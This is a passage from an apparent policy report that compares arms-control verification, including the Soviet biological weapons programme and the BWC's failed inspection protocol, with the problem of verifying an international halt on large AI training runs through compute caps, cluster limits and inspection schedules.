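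The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want to weaken him while they were negotiating much larger arms reductions with him. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At one, in Siberia, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, although only one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta were allowed to keep the virus. The site's director then denied this work.

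Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's leader when the Soviet Union broke up, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In early 1992 he acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued, and in April he banned it by decree. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 outbreak. Russia's declaration that year gave March 1992 as the end of its offensive work. Britain and the United States thought the declaration was incomplete. Alibek moved to the United States that autumn, and his account of the programme went well beyond Russia's.

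Independent scientists later confirmed the cause of the outbreak. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. The team's results, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, starting at the military laboratory. Farm animals had died along the same line for up to 50 kilometres. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979. The team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

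In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another, starting with civilian ones. Their experts exchanged visits in 1993 and 1994. American and British teams visited former Biopreparat factories, while Russian teams looked for signs of an American programme at sites that included plants of the drug company Pfizer. The agreement was supposed to extend to military laboratories, but Russia never let the visitors into its own, and the talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s. The laboratory at Sverdlovsk is still closed to outsiders. Recent American government reports conclude that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

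The Soviet breach therefore lasted 17 years, starting the day the treaty took effect. An accident made other governments suspicious after four years, and a defector gave them details they could act on after more than 14. The consultation procedure and the declarations did nothing to expose the breach. The Soviet Union also suffered very little when it was caught, because its rivals kept quiet and imposed no sanctions. In the earlier bet on cheating, both the chance of detection and the loss if detected were low.

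### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the treaty's members asked government experts to study how compliance could be checked. The group, known as VEREX, assessed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Some worked from a distance, such as satellite images, surveys of scientific publications and compulsory declarations. Others required access to sites, such as staff interviews, audits of records, sampling and permanently installed instruments. The experts found that no single measure could reliably separate forbidden from permitted work, but that some combinations would strengthen the treaty.

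On the basis of this report, members set up a negotiating group. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who later ran the CTBTO, chaired it from 1995. By the spring of 2001 he had a draft protocol of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare certain kinds of site, including biological defence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, and a member could have demanded an investigation of any suspicious site or outbreak, subject to a vote by an executive council.

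The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001, along with any further attempt to amend it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the measures would not expose or deter a determined cheat, since a state could hide a weapons programme behind legitimate work or in sites it had no duty to declare. He also said the visits would put secrets of American biological defence and of drug companies at risk. Washington feared, too, that the protocol would weaken the controls it and its allies place on exports of sensitive equipment. In December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

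The American rejection angered other governments, but the United States was not the only obstacle. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador who attended the last stage of the negotiations, later recalled that members still differed widely on many fundamental issues. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen the same export controls that Washington wanted to protect. Because the United States rejected the protocol, it never became clear whether the remaining disputes could be resolved.

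In September 2001, a few weeks after the United States made its argument about secrecy, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada. The US government said both projects were defensive, meant to learn what an enemy might do, but it had included neither in its annual declarations. Inspectors would have had trouble telling this work from a weapons programme, so the United States had another reason to avoid inspections, even if it was keeping the treaty.

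### The Working Group and its last five days

Members did not seriously discuss verification again for two decades. In 2022 they set up a Working Group, which Meyer now chairs, to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty in seven areas, one of which is compliance and verification. The group's mandate ends this month.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends leaving the design of an inspection system to a new body open to all members. That body would consider on-site and remote checks, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate accusations quickly, and whether the treaty needs a permanent organisation. The treaty's office estimated in August 2025 that 20 days of meetings a year would cost about $600,000, close to a third of the present budget. Under the draft, unless members called a special conference sooner, the body would report its proposals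 to the review conference that Meyer expects in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect.

By February 2026 all members accepted that the new body should exist, but they disagreed about what it should verify. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them. Other states wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including Article X, which promises members access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries sometimes refuse to sell equipment that could help a weapons programme, such as fermenters, and some importing countries regard these refusals as a breach of Article X. If verification covered it, a government that refused such a sale could be accused of violating the treaty.

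The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August, produced a compromise. On the last morning, the Dutch diplomat handling the subject proposed that the new body discuss three things taken from Article I: forbidden activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. Nobody objected, according to the United Nations transcript. Delegates have now formally agreed on almost all of the list of topics for the verification talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and have agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the whole draft.

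Less is settled than that percentage suggests. All of the agreement is provisional, so a state can abandon any paragraph if the complete report fails. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures on the first day, and that the facilitator still listed the issue as a difficulty on the fourth. Guthrie's account of the closing day mentions no settlement. Meyer set aside another dispute, over how far the new bodies would have to decide by consensus. Some delegations complain that consensus has become a veto, and some of the few that insist on it most strongly have used it to block agreements. Russia halted a plan for a special conference in December 2024 and blocked the agenda of the annual meeting a year later. Iran has also objected to the draft. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is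 Working to Keep Up* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes export controls as still deeply contested.

The tenth and final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

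### The American proposal for AI verification

President Trump surprised most specialists in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted talks on verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and no government department published a plan. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical and biological weapons specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes what happened next in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). The United States submitted no paper on the subject to the Working Group. In December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where the main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, who accused China of secret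 nuclear testing two months later. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, detect attacks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked and could be trusted, the speakers avoided the question.

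The emphasis had not changed by August 2026. The programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists an American and German event on AI tools for implementing the convention. It separates practical near-term uses from opportunities that need more mature models and better data.

In the search for violations, better data may be harder to get than better AI models. AI systems can already process far more shipping records, publications and satellite images than human analysts can, and they might detect a purchase or a building that people would miss. But a secret military laboratory publishes nothing, and the treaty's own records consist of unchecked declarations from about half its members. Even an excellent system would produce only suspicions, and no one has the right to visit a site to check them. It is also hard to imagine Iran accepting a finding from American software that it could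 not examine.

Fluegel, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, found both enthusiasm and scepticism among specialists, but nobody who expected AI to close the verification gap on its own. He still thought the speech was worth acting on, because high-level American interest in the treaty is rare and offers of AI tools might sustain that interest. He warned that the opportunity would pass without quick action, and the limited follow-up since then suggests that it may have.

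### Impossible to check, or never wanted?

One explanation for the lack of inspectors is that biology cannot be checked. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a factory and look for a shortfall. Guthrie points out that this works badly for living things, because they reproduce and die. A gram of bacteria that doubles every hour becomes more than a tonne after 20 hours, given enough broth and tank space, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. A state could destroy its stock before a visit and start again from a single vial.

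The equipment also reveals little about its purpose. The Pentagon built its Nevada factory from parts that anyone could buy, partly to see whether the purchases would attract attention, and they did not. The experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 knew from Pasechnik where to look, but their hosts could still offer innocent explanations for much of what they saw. Fluegel reports that a growing number of specialists think true verification may be impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a weapons programme.

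The other explanation is that governments did not want anyone checking. The strongest evidence comes from Iraq, where inspectors could not count bacteria but could track the nutrients used to grow them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the power to go almost anywhere in the country. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of these nutrients, far more than its hospitals could have needed, and that Iraq could not account for much of them. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected the next month.

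Sverdlovsk is also evidence that checks can work. Meselson's team identified the source of the outbreak more than 13 years later from interviews, a map, weather records and preserved tissue. Inspectors with access to the city in 1979 would have had much better evidence. The visits between Russia, Britain and the United States broke down over access to military laboratories, which better science would not have solved. Governments have also shown little interest in what is technically possible. According to Guthrie, nobody has thoroughly examined the science of verifying the treaty since the VEREX report of 1993, which came out before cheap gene sequencing made it far easier to identify germs and trace their origins.

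Neither explanation is enough by itself. Inspectors in Iraq, which had lost a war, had powers that no government would grant voluntarily, yet they needed four years to get a confession. The visits in the 2001 draft would have been much less intrusive, and Mahley was probably right that they would rarely have caught a careful cheat. But the draft also provided for investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which is what was needed after the one at Sverdlovsk. Nobody knows how to prove that no laboratory in a large country is working on a weapon, and for a programme of a few dozen people the biological explanation is probably sufficient. But the Soviet programme had tens of thousands of workers and factories with 20,000-litre tanks, and Moscow could not have kept it hidden under a treaty that gave outsiders the right to inspect.

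## What made one ban checkable and the other not

A ban on biological weapons was hard to check and governments were reluctant to try, but the history of one treaty cannot show how much each factor mattered. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many weapons and negotiations.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to agree on limits for some of these technologies but not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector would see. Warships score high on both. Their guns and armour distinguish them from cargo ships, but an inspector at a shipyard may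 learn about much of a country's fleet.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and compared them with the record of arms control negotiations. Prospects for agreement were worst for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. They call this combination the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern satellites and modern biotechnology in it. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

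Difficulty in telling civilian from military uses was a smaller obstacle on its own. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet most states let international inspectors into such plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept this because nuclear technology is specialized, so a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or its other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal nuclear know-how for the Soviet Union, but they raised no wider military risk and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

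Nuclear testing is easy to classify, though it is not among the 24 technologies because a test is an act and not a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union once explored peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as excavation. The 1996 treaty bans these too, so an inspector doesn't have to determine why someone set off a bomb. The biological treaty bans activities based on their purpose, so an inspector would mainly have to determine what that purpose was.

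A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. At the time, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still launched from open pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the change in the rockets and say that better American satellites had little to do with it. Vaynman also co-wrote *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which attributes it to the satellites.

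If better sensors made the missile deals possible, a halt on large AI training runs depends mainly on inventing better instruments. If the separation of the hardware made them possible, states could agree to keep large training clusters physically different from the ones that serve customers. Developers are currently making the two more alike, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Peaceful and military uses of spacecraft also became harder to separate in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

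Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". They expect any sign of military use to lie deep in a system's code, and they expect AI to spread so widely that no government would let a rival inspect its systems. This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI but a weaker one against a training halt, which would apply to every run above a certain size, so a verifier would not need to know whether a model was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman describe a comparable option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could not tell civilian vehicle production from military. They could have banned motor vehicles altogether, which would have been easy to check but very expensive. A training halt would also be expensive, because it would give up civilian models as well.

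The data also leave out components such as microprocessors, so they include no attempts to limit anything like AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe think most of the technologies they excluded would fall in the dead zone, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. That makes the absence of agreements hard to interpret.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm while the other watches. A deal has to give the watching state a good enough chance of catching a breach. It must also not reveal so much that the watching state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. Agreement is possible only when

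least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness the inspected state can safely allow

The left side depends on the temptation to cheat, which for a single period (ignoring any discount for the future) is

temptation = λ × (W − V) − k

A state's temptation to cheat is λ(W − V) − k, where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within the period, W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapon, V is what it can expect if others catch it and respond, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose W − V is 100 and k is 2. If the effort has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone can react, the temptation is 3. At 50 per cent it is 48. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked without inspectors because λ was low, since a battleship took years to build in an open dock where spies could watch it, whereas a large training run may take a month.

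The risk a state takes by admitting inspectors depends on what else they would find. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces between the wars because visitors would have seen how low its stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. The US government took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

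American and Soviet negotiators found a way round the problem for medium-range missiles in their treaty of 1987. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two countries had until then checked their missile agreements only with national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence). The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The treaty included a sensor at a missile factory's gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

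Monitoring a data centre would require something like the sensor at the gate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what a monitor might request to confirm that a training run stayed under a threshold: the number of chips, their connections, how busy they were and the traffic between them. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly a country can mobilise computing and which sites do national security work. Even summary figures, collected over months, might reveal the pattern of a company's experiments.

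Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, and the inspections in Iraq set a poor precedent for that. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find arms control easier, because outsiders already know more about them. This advantage would be uneven between the United States and China, since the same inspection would probably reveal more new information about China.

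### The three bans compared

| | Nuclear test ban | Biological weapons ban | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sign of a breach | Shock waves, sometimes radioactive gas | Usually none without a leak | Heavy power use, heat, many chips |
| Distance at which it shows | Thousands of kilometres for a large test | Usually inside the building | Satellites can see the site, but not what it computes |
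| Civilian uses | Almost none, and the treaty bans them too | Medicine, farming, food | Nearly all AI services, and much science |
| Number of sites | Few in practice | Very many | Few for the largest runs, more if a state splits the work |
| Secrets at risk | Mainly nuclear weapons work | Drug makers' processes, biological defence | Model designs, customers' data, military and intelligence work |
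| Time from breach to profit | Data at once, a better weapon after years | Weeks to grow an agent, often years to make a weapon | Weeks or months |
| Can others undo the gain? | Not the knowledge, but new weapons take time | Partly, since a state can regrow its stock from a vial | Hardly, since copies of the weights are easy to hide |

A nuclear explosion produces waves that a tester can muffle but not prevent, whereas the visible signs of a training run come from the equipment rather than the training. Radioactive xenon can show that a blast was nuclear, but nothing a data centre gives off shows whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Still, a verifier who can find the large data centres has a much easier job than one looking for a germ laboratory. Other governments began to suspect the Soviet biological weapons programme only because anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk.

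A violator can partly hide a large training run by slowing it down. Spreading a 10^26 FLOP run over nine and a half months would cut its power draw to about 15 megawatts, which is much harder to pick out among ordinary data centres. At Lop Nur, too, the evidence was weakest for the smallest possible tests. The comparison is imperfect, because a state learns less from a tiny nuclear test than from a large one, while a slow training run can produce the same model as a fast one.

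Civilian uses and secrets seem to make a halt harder to verify than the test ban, and perhaps harder than the biological weapons ban. Few businesses need to be near a nuclear test site. A vaccine factory's trade secrets concern vaccines, whereas a single large data centre may hold the work of thousands of unrelated customers, including government agencies, alongside the owner's models. But a halt would involve fewer sites than the biological weapons ban, since germs can grow in any suitable tank.

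The last two rows are the most discouraging for a halt. After a forbidden nuclear test, a state still has to design, build and deploy a weapon, which gives its rivals time to respond. An AI model is useful on the day training ends, and Daley points out that finding the run after somebody has copied the model gives no warning. But a copied model still needs chips to run on, and running it for millions of users takes a great many. If other states knew where the chips were, they could limit how much a state gained from an illegal model without finding every copy.

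### Who decides that a check is good enough

None of these comparisons determines how much risk a government should accept. Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) traces the test-ban negotiations and finds that states agreed on verification when the important players wanted a treaty and thought workable checks would not be too burdensome. Opponents of a treaty made the verification problems worse to block one. Her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, extends the history into the Clinton years and argues that American assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder.

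When the superpowers renegotiated how to check their limits on underground tests between 1982 and 1990, opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the uncertainty in American seismic monitoring and presented it as a fatal flaw, according to *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993). Richard Nixon had used a similar tactic a decade earlier, according to his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, who is quoted in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*. Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would refuse.

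Such tactics work because a sceptic can always raise another doubt. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that evidence can prove a breach but never full compliance. People can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, because they began with different estimates. Suppose the 2020 signal near Lop Nur was three times as likely to appear with a secret test as without one. An analyst who had thought a test as likely as not would now put the chance at 75 per cent, while one who had thought it 2 per cent likely would put it at 6 per cent.

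Some technical objections have merit. A test can be muffled in a cavity, and explosions below the network's 500-ton threshold can help an experienced nuclear power. A government that mainly fears new nuclear states could reasonably find the network adequate, while one that mainly fears China could reasonably find it inadequate. Under a training halt, governments would have the same argument about how large a hidden run must be to matter. Daley expects opponents to cite each possible evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable and to demand more access, which would make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

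### Earlier comparisons with AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on testing, and found that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. Earlier nuclear inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, although every programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Baker thinks checking chips could be about as manageable if states first develop methods that protect secrets and set up a limited system that they can tighten later. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear power plants are, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases, so disclosing where data centres are should not be impossible.

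The finding of "no known major failure" rests on little evidence, since Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under any of the strongest systems. A system that caught only half of all attempts would still have a one in eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also omits undetected breaches. If the American accusation about Lop Nur is correct, the monitoring network recorded a nuclear test and could not identify it as one. The explosion would probably have been smaller than the network was meant to catch, so it would not count as a failure of the network.

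Baker's advice to start small fits the nuclear history. Inspectors began with research reactors, and governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Biology also started small, with the declarations of 1986. The exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme was a much bigger scandal than Iraq's, yet the negotiations that followed collapsed in 2001. One likely reason is that nuclear inspectors already had a legal right to enter sites, which governments only had to extend, while the biological treaty had no inspectors. If so, a first agreement on AI should include at least some access to data centres, because declarations alone might never lead to anything stronger.

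*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws on five arrangements, including the biological ban, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, and concludes that strong inspection powers are essential. The Soviet case supports this, since defectors exposed a programme that the treaty's procedures had missed. But the comparison probably overstates what inspections achieve, because states tend to accept inspectors where checking is easier and less revealing, so the treaties with inspectors had better prospects from the start. Inspection powers can also disappear. Russia halted the START inspections in August 2022, and Mayhew and colleagues report that the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals has since expired without a replacement.

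The biological case does not fit two of Wasil and colleagues' other lessons well. They expect states to accept more openness when they see a greater danger, but the United States knew by 2001 how large the Soviet programme had been and still rejected the inspection protocol. Wasil and colleagues also recommend attracting members by sharing the technology's benefits. The Biological Weapons Convention promises to do this, but disputes over how to keep that promise have helped to hold up verification.

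### The race for a lasting lead

All of these theories assume that both sides would rather stop than race. Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a set size. He thinks it could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, and if being caught by surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. If a large enough lead would be decisive and lasting, the country in front would have no reason to let its rival watch, however good the verification.

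Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers the fear that a rival could cheat its way to a decisive breakthrough. Cheating under a deal should be compared with having no deal, when the rival would be racing anyway, but people who fear a breakthrough usually compare it with a world in which nobody cheats. If monitoring revealed a breach at once, the other side would know as much as in an open race and could respond just as fast. It would have lost nothing by signing, and until the breach both sides would have saved the cost of racing. A deal is therefore possible however decisive the weapon, as long as monitoring does not expose other secrets. The state that expected to win the race would still want something in return for holding back.

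That condition is a serious one for data centres. AI also differs from the weapons in the model, where arming only uses up resources, so stopping always leaves something to share. Training a large AI system also produces medicines, software and profits. Whether a halt saves more than it gives up depends on how dangerous the next systems are. MIRI, which expects disaster, would say that it saves almost everything, while Amodei thinks the benefits are too great to forgo.

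Leaders may also be less sure of winning than the objection assumes. Amodei believes the American lead is short. A government that has so short a lead and cannot be certain of keeping it has some reason to want warning of what its rival is training.

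## Defining the banned training run

The nuclear test ban prohibits every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, so a breach is easy to define. A halt on large training runs can't prohibit all computing, because nearly all of it is harmless. Its drafters have to decide which computing to forbid, and their choice largely determines what verifiers must look for and how often.

### Four possible rules

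Most proposals cap the total FLOP of a single run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) called for a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed limit, enforced by an international agency. A cap would not affect most AI work, since few runs come near the size of the largest. But compliance is awkward to check because the total builds up over weeks. An inspector who finds a cluster training a model can estimate how fast the run is going, but not how long it has been going or whether clusters elsewhere are contributing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cheating state could spread the work over several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

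A cap on cluster size instead limits how much computing power a developer can bring together. An inspector can check this in one visit, since outsiders can measure chip speed, memory and the links between devices, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But the cap has to be low to achieve much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites typical proposals of 10^20 FLOP a second for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster at that speed limit would hold about 100,000 H100s and, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would exceed the limit for a training run in three days. A much lower cap would do little harm to inference, since one copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips. The verifier would then have to check that separate clusters were not working together over a network.

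States could also ban all training and allow only inference. The verifier would then not need to add up FLOP, because any training would be a breach. But since training and inference look alike from outside a data center, the verifier would need instruments or people inside it.

The rule closest to the test ban is a full shutdown of AI chips. A shut-down site should be cold and draw almost no electricity, and the verifier can check this with a satellite or a meter. The verifier still has to know that nobody has moved the chips elsewhere. A shutdown would also end every service that depends on the chips, which is why few proposals start there.

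### The limits in actual drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text written by MIRI researchers, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller ones would not. States would also have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored site.

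A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, meaning any further training of a finished model. It applies to every model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop developers from improving them much. The limit would also have to apply to the total post-training of each model, or a developer could get around it by splitting the training into smaller runs.

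The treaty defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights by a learning method, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which leaves developers little room to relabel a run as something else. Chips can do more operations a second if each handles fewer digits, so Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their equivalent at 16 bits, whichever is higher. A developer therefore gains nothing by switching number format.

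A developer seeking approval would hand over all its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Either government could therefore block the other's medium-sized projects, including ones that compete with its own companies. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but each member of its governing council, initially the United States and China, can veto an exception.

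These limits are far below the size of current training runs. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24, and neither was the largest run of its time. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their biggest runs. Outside estimates for 2025 reach several times 10^26, hundreds of times the proposed ban threshold. If the UN board's rate of doubling every six months has continued, the biggest runs of late 2026 are above 10^27.

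The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26. Both thresholds were set to trigger extra duties, not to ban training runs. Regulators have no technical way to verify a training run, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, so both rules depend on what companies choose to disclose.

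Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They compare the limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had. But a government can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model the way a navy can prove that it has scrapped a battleship.

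### How long a breach takes

Solving the earlier formula for time shows how much warning a verifier gets:

days to reach the limit = limit ÷ (chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

The table uses the earlier example's assumption that each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. It covers the three limits in the MIRI treaty and a run of 10^26 FLOP.

| H100s | 10^22 (needs approval) | 10^23 (post-training ban) | 10^24 (training ban) | 10^26 |
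|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Suppose the ban applies at 10^26 operations and inspectors visit each site once a month, with a 20 per cent chance of recognising a banned run on each visit. A cheat with 10,000 chips needs 289 days and will receive about nine visits, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent. A cheat with 100,000 chips will probably receive one visit, so the chance is 20 per cent. In the earlier bet on cheating, a state with as much to gain as to lose is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. For the larger cluster, inspectors would need four visits, roughly one a week, which would raise the chance to 59 per cent. The figures for repeated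 visits are generous to the inspectors, because a trick that fools them once may fool them every time.

The verifier also needs time to act. Under the test ban, inspectors have six days from a request to arrive, which is fast enough for a run that lasts a month. It is too slow for a limit of 10^24 operations, which 10,000 chips can exceed in three days and 100,000 chips in seven hours. A low limit therefore requires either continuous monitoring at large sites or a physical restriction that stops the chips there from training.

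Lowering the limit a hundredfold means visiting far more sites just as often. A thousand chips need 29 days to reach 10^24, the same time that 100,000 chips need to reach 10^26, so weekly visits would suit both. But a thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million at the 2025 price, against about $3 billion for the larger cluster, so many more organisations can afford them.

The 16-chip allowance mostly works as intended. Scher and colleagues argue that an illegally large training run on unmonitored hardware would be impracticably slow, and 16 chips would need five years to complete one. Their post-training ban is less secure, since 16 chips could exceed its threshold in six months.

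### Why a fixed limit wears out

A limit on FLOP controls capability only while capability depends mainly on FLOP. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 8 × 10^25 today. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall to 10^22, the level at which the treaty now begins to require approval, in a little over four years. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 chips to fewer than two in two years. Soon after that, ordinary home computers would be a concern, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try.

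The threefold rate is an average of uneven progress. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the trend by finding later models that match an earlier one's capability with less training, but it had too few examples to tell whether small and large runs improve at the same rate. This uncertainty matters because a halt would confine everyone to small runs, so the rate of improvement for those runs would be the relevant one.

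Reinforcement learning also weakens the limit, because some of the most valuable training may take the least computing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the score a model earns in training rises fastest over roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours. At an H100's useful speed, this is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the level at which the MIRI treaty would require approval. Larger models need more computing for each step, so the figure does not carry over directly to the frontier.

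Reinforcement learning also makes a run harder to measure, because so much of it is inference. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the EU's counting method, which uses the same formula. It counts 32 extra chips that only ran another model to score the attempts of the model being trained. A developer that left out the computation for the scoring, or for the attempts, would report a smaller run for the same training. A treaty has to specify which of these operations count.

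Developers can also train on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. The new run can use much less compute because it copies what the stronger model has already learned. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about 10^19 FLOP, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The experiment shows that the size of the last training run can be a very poor guide to what the finished model can do. Because the team started from a capable open model, it doesn't show that anyone can build a frontier system this way.

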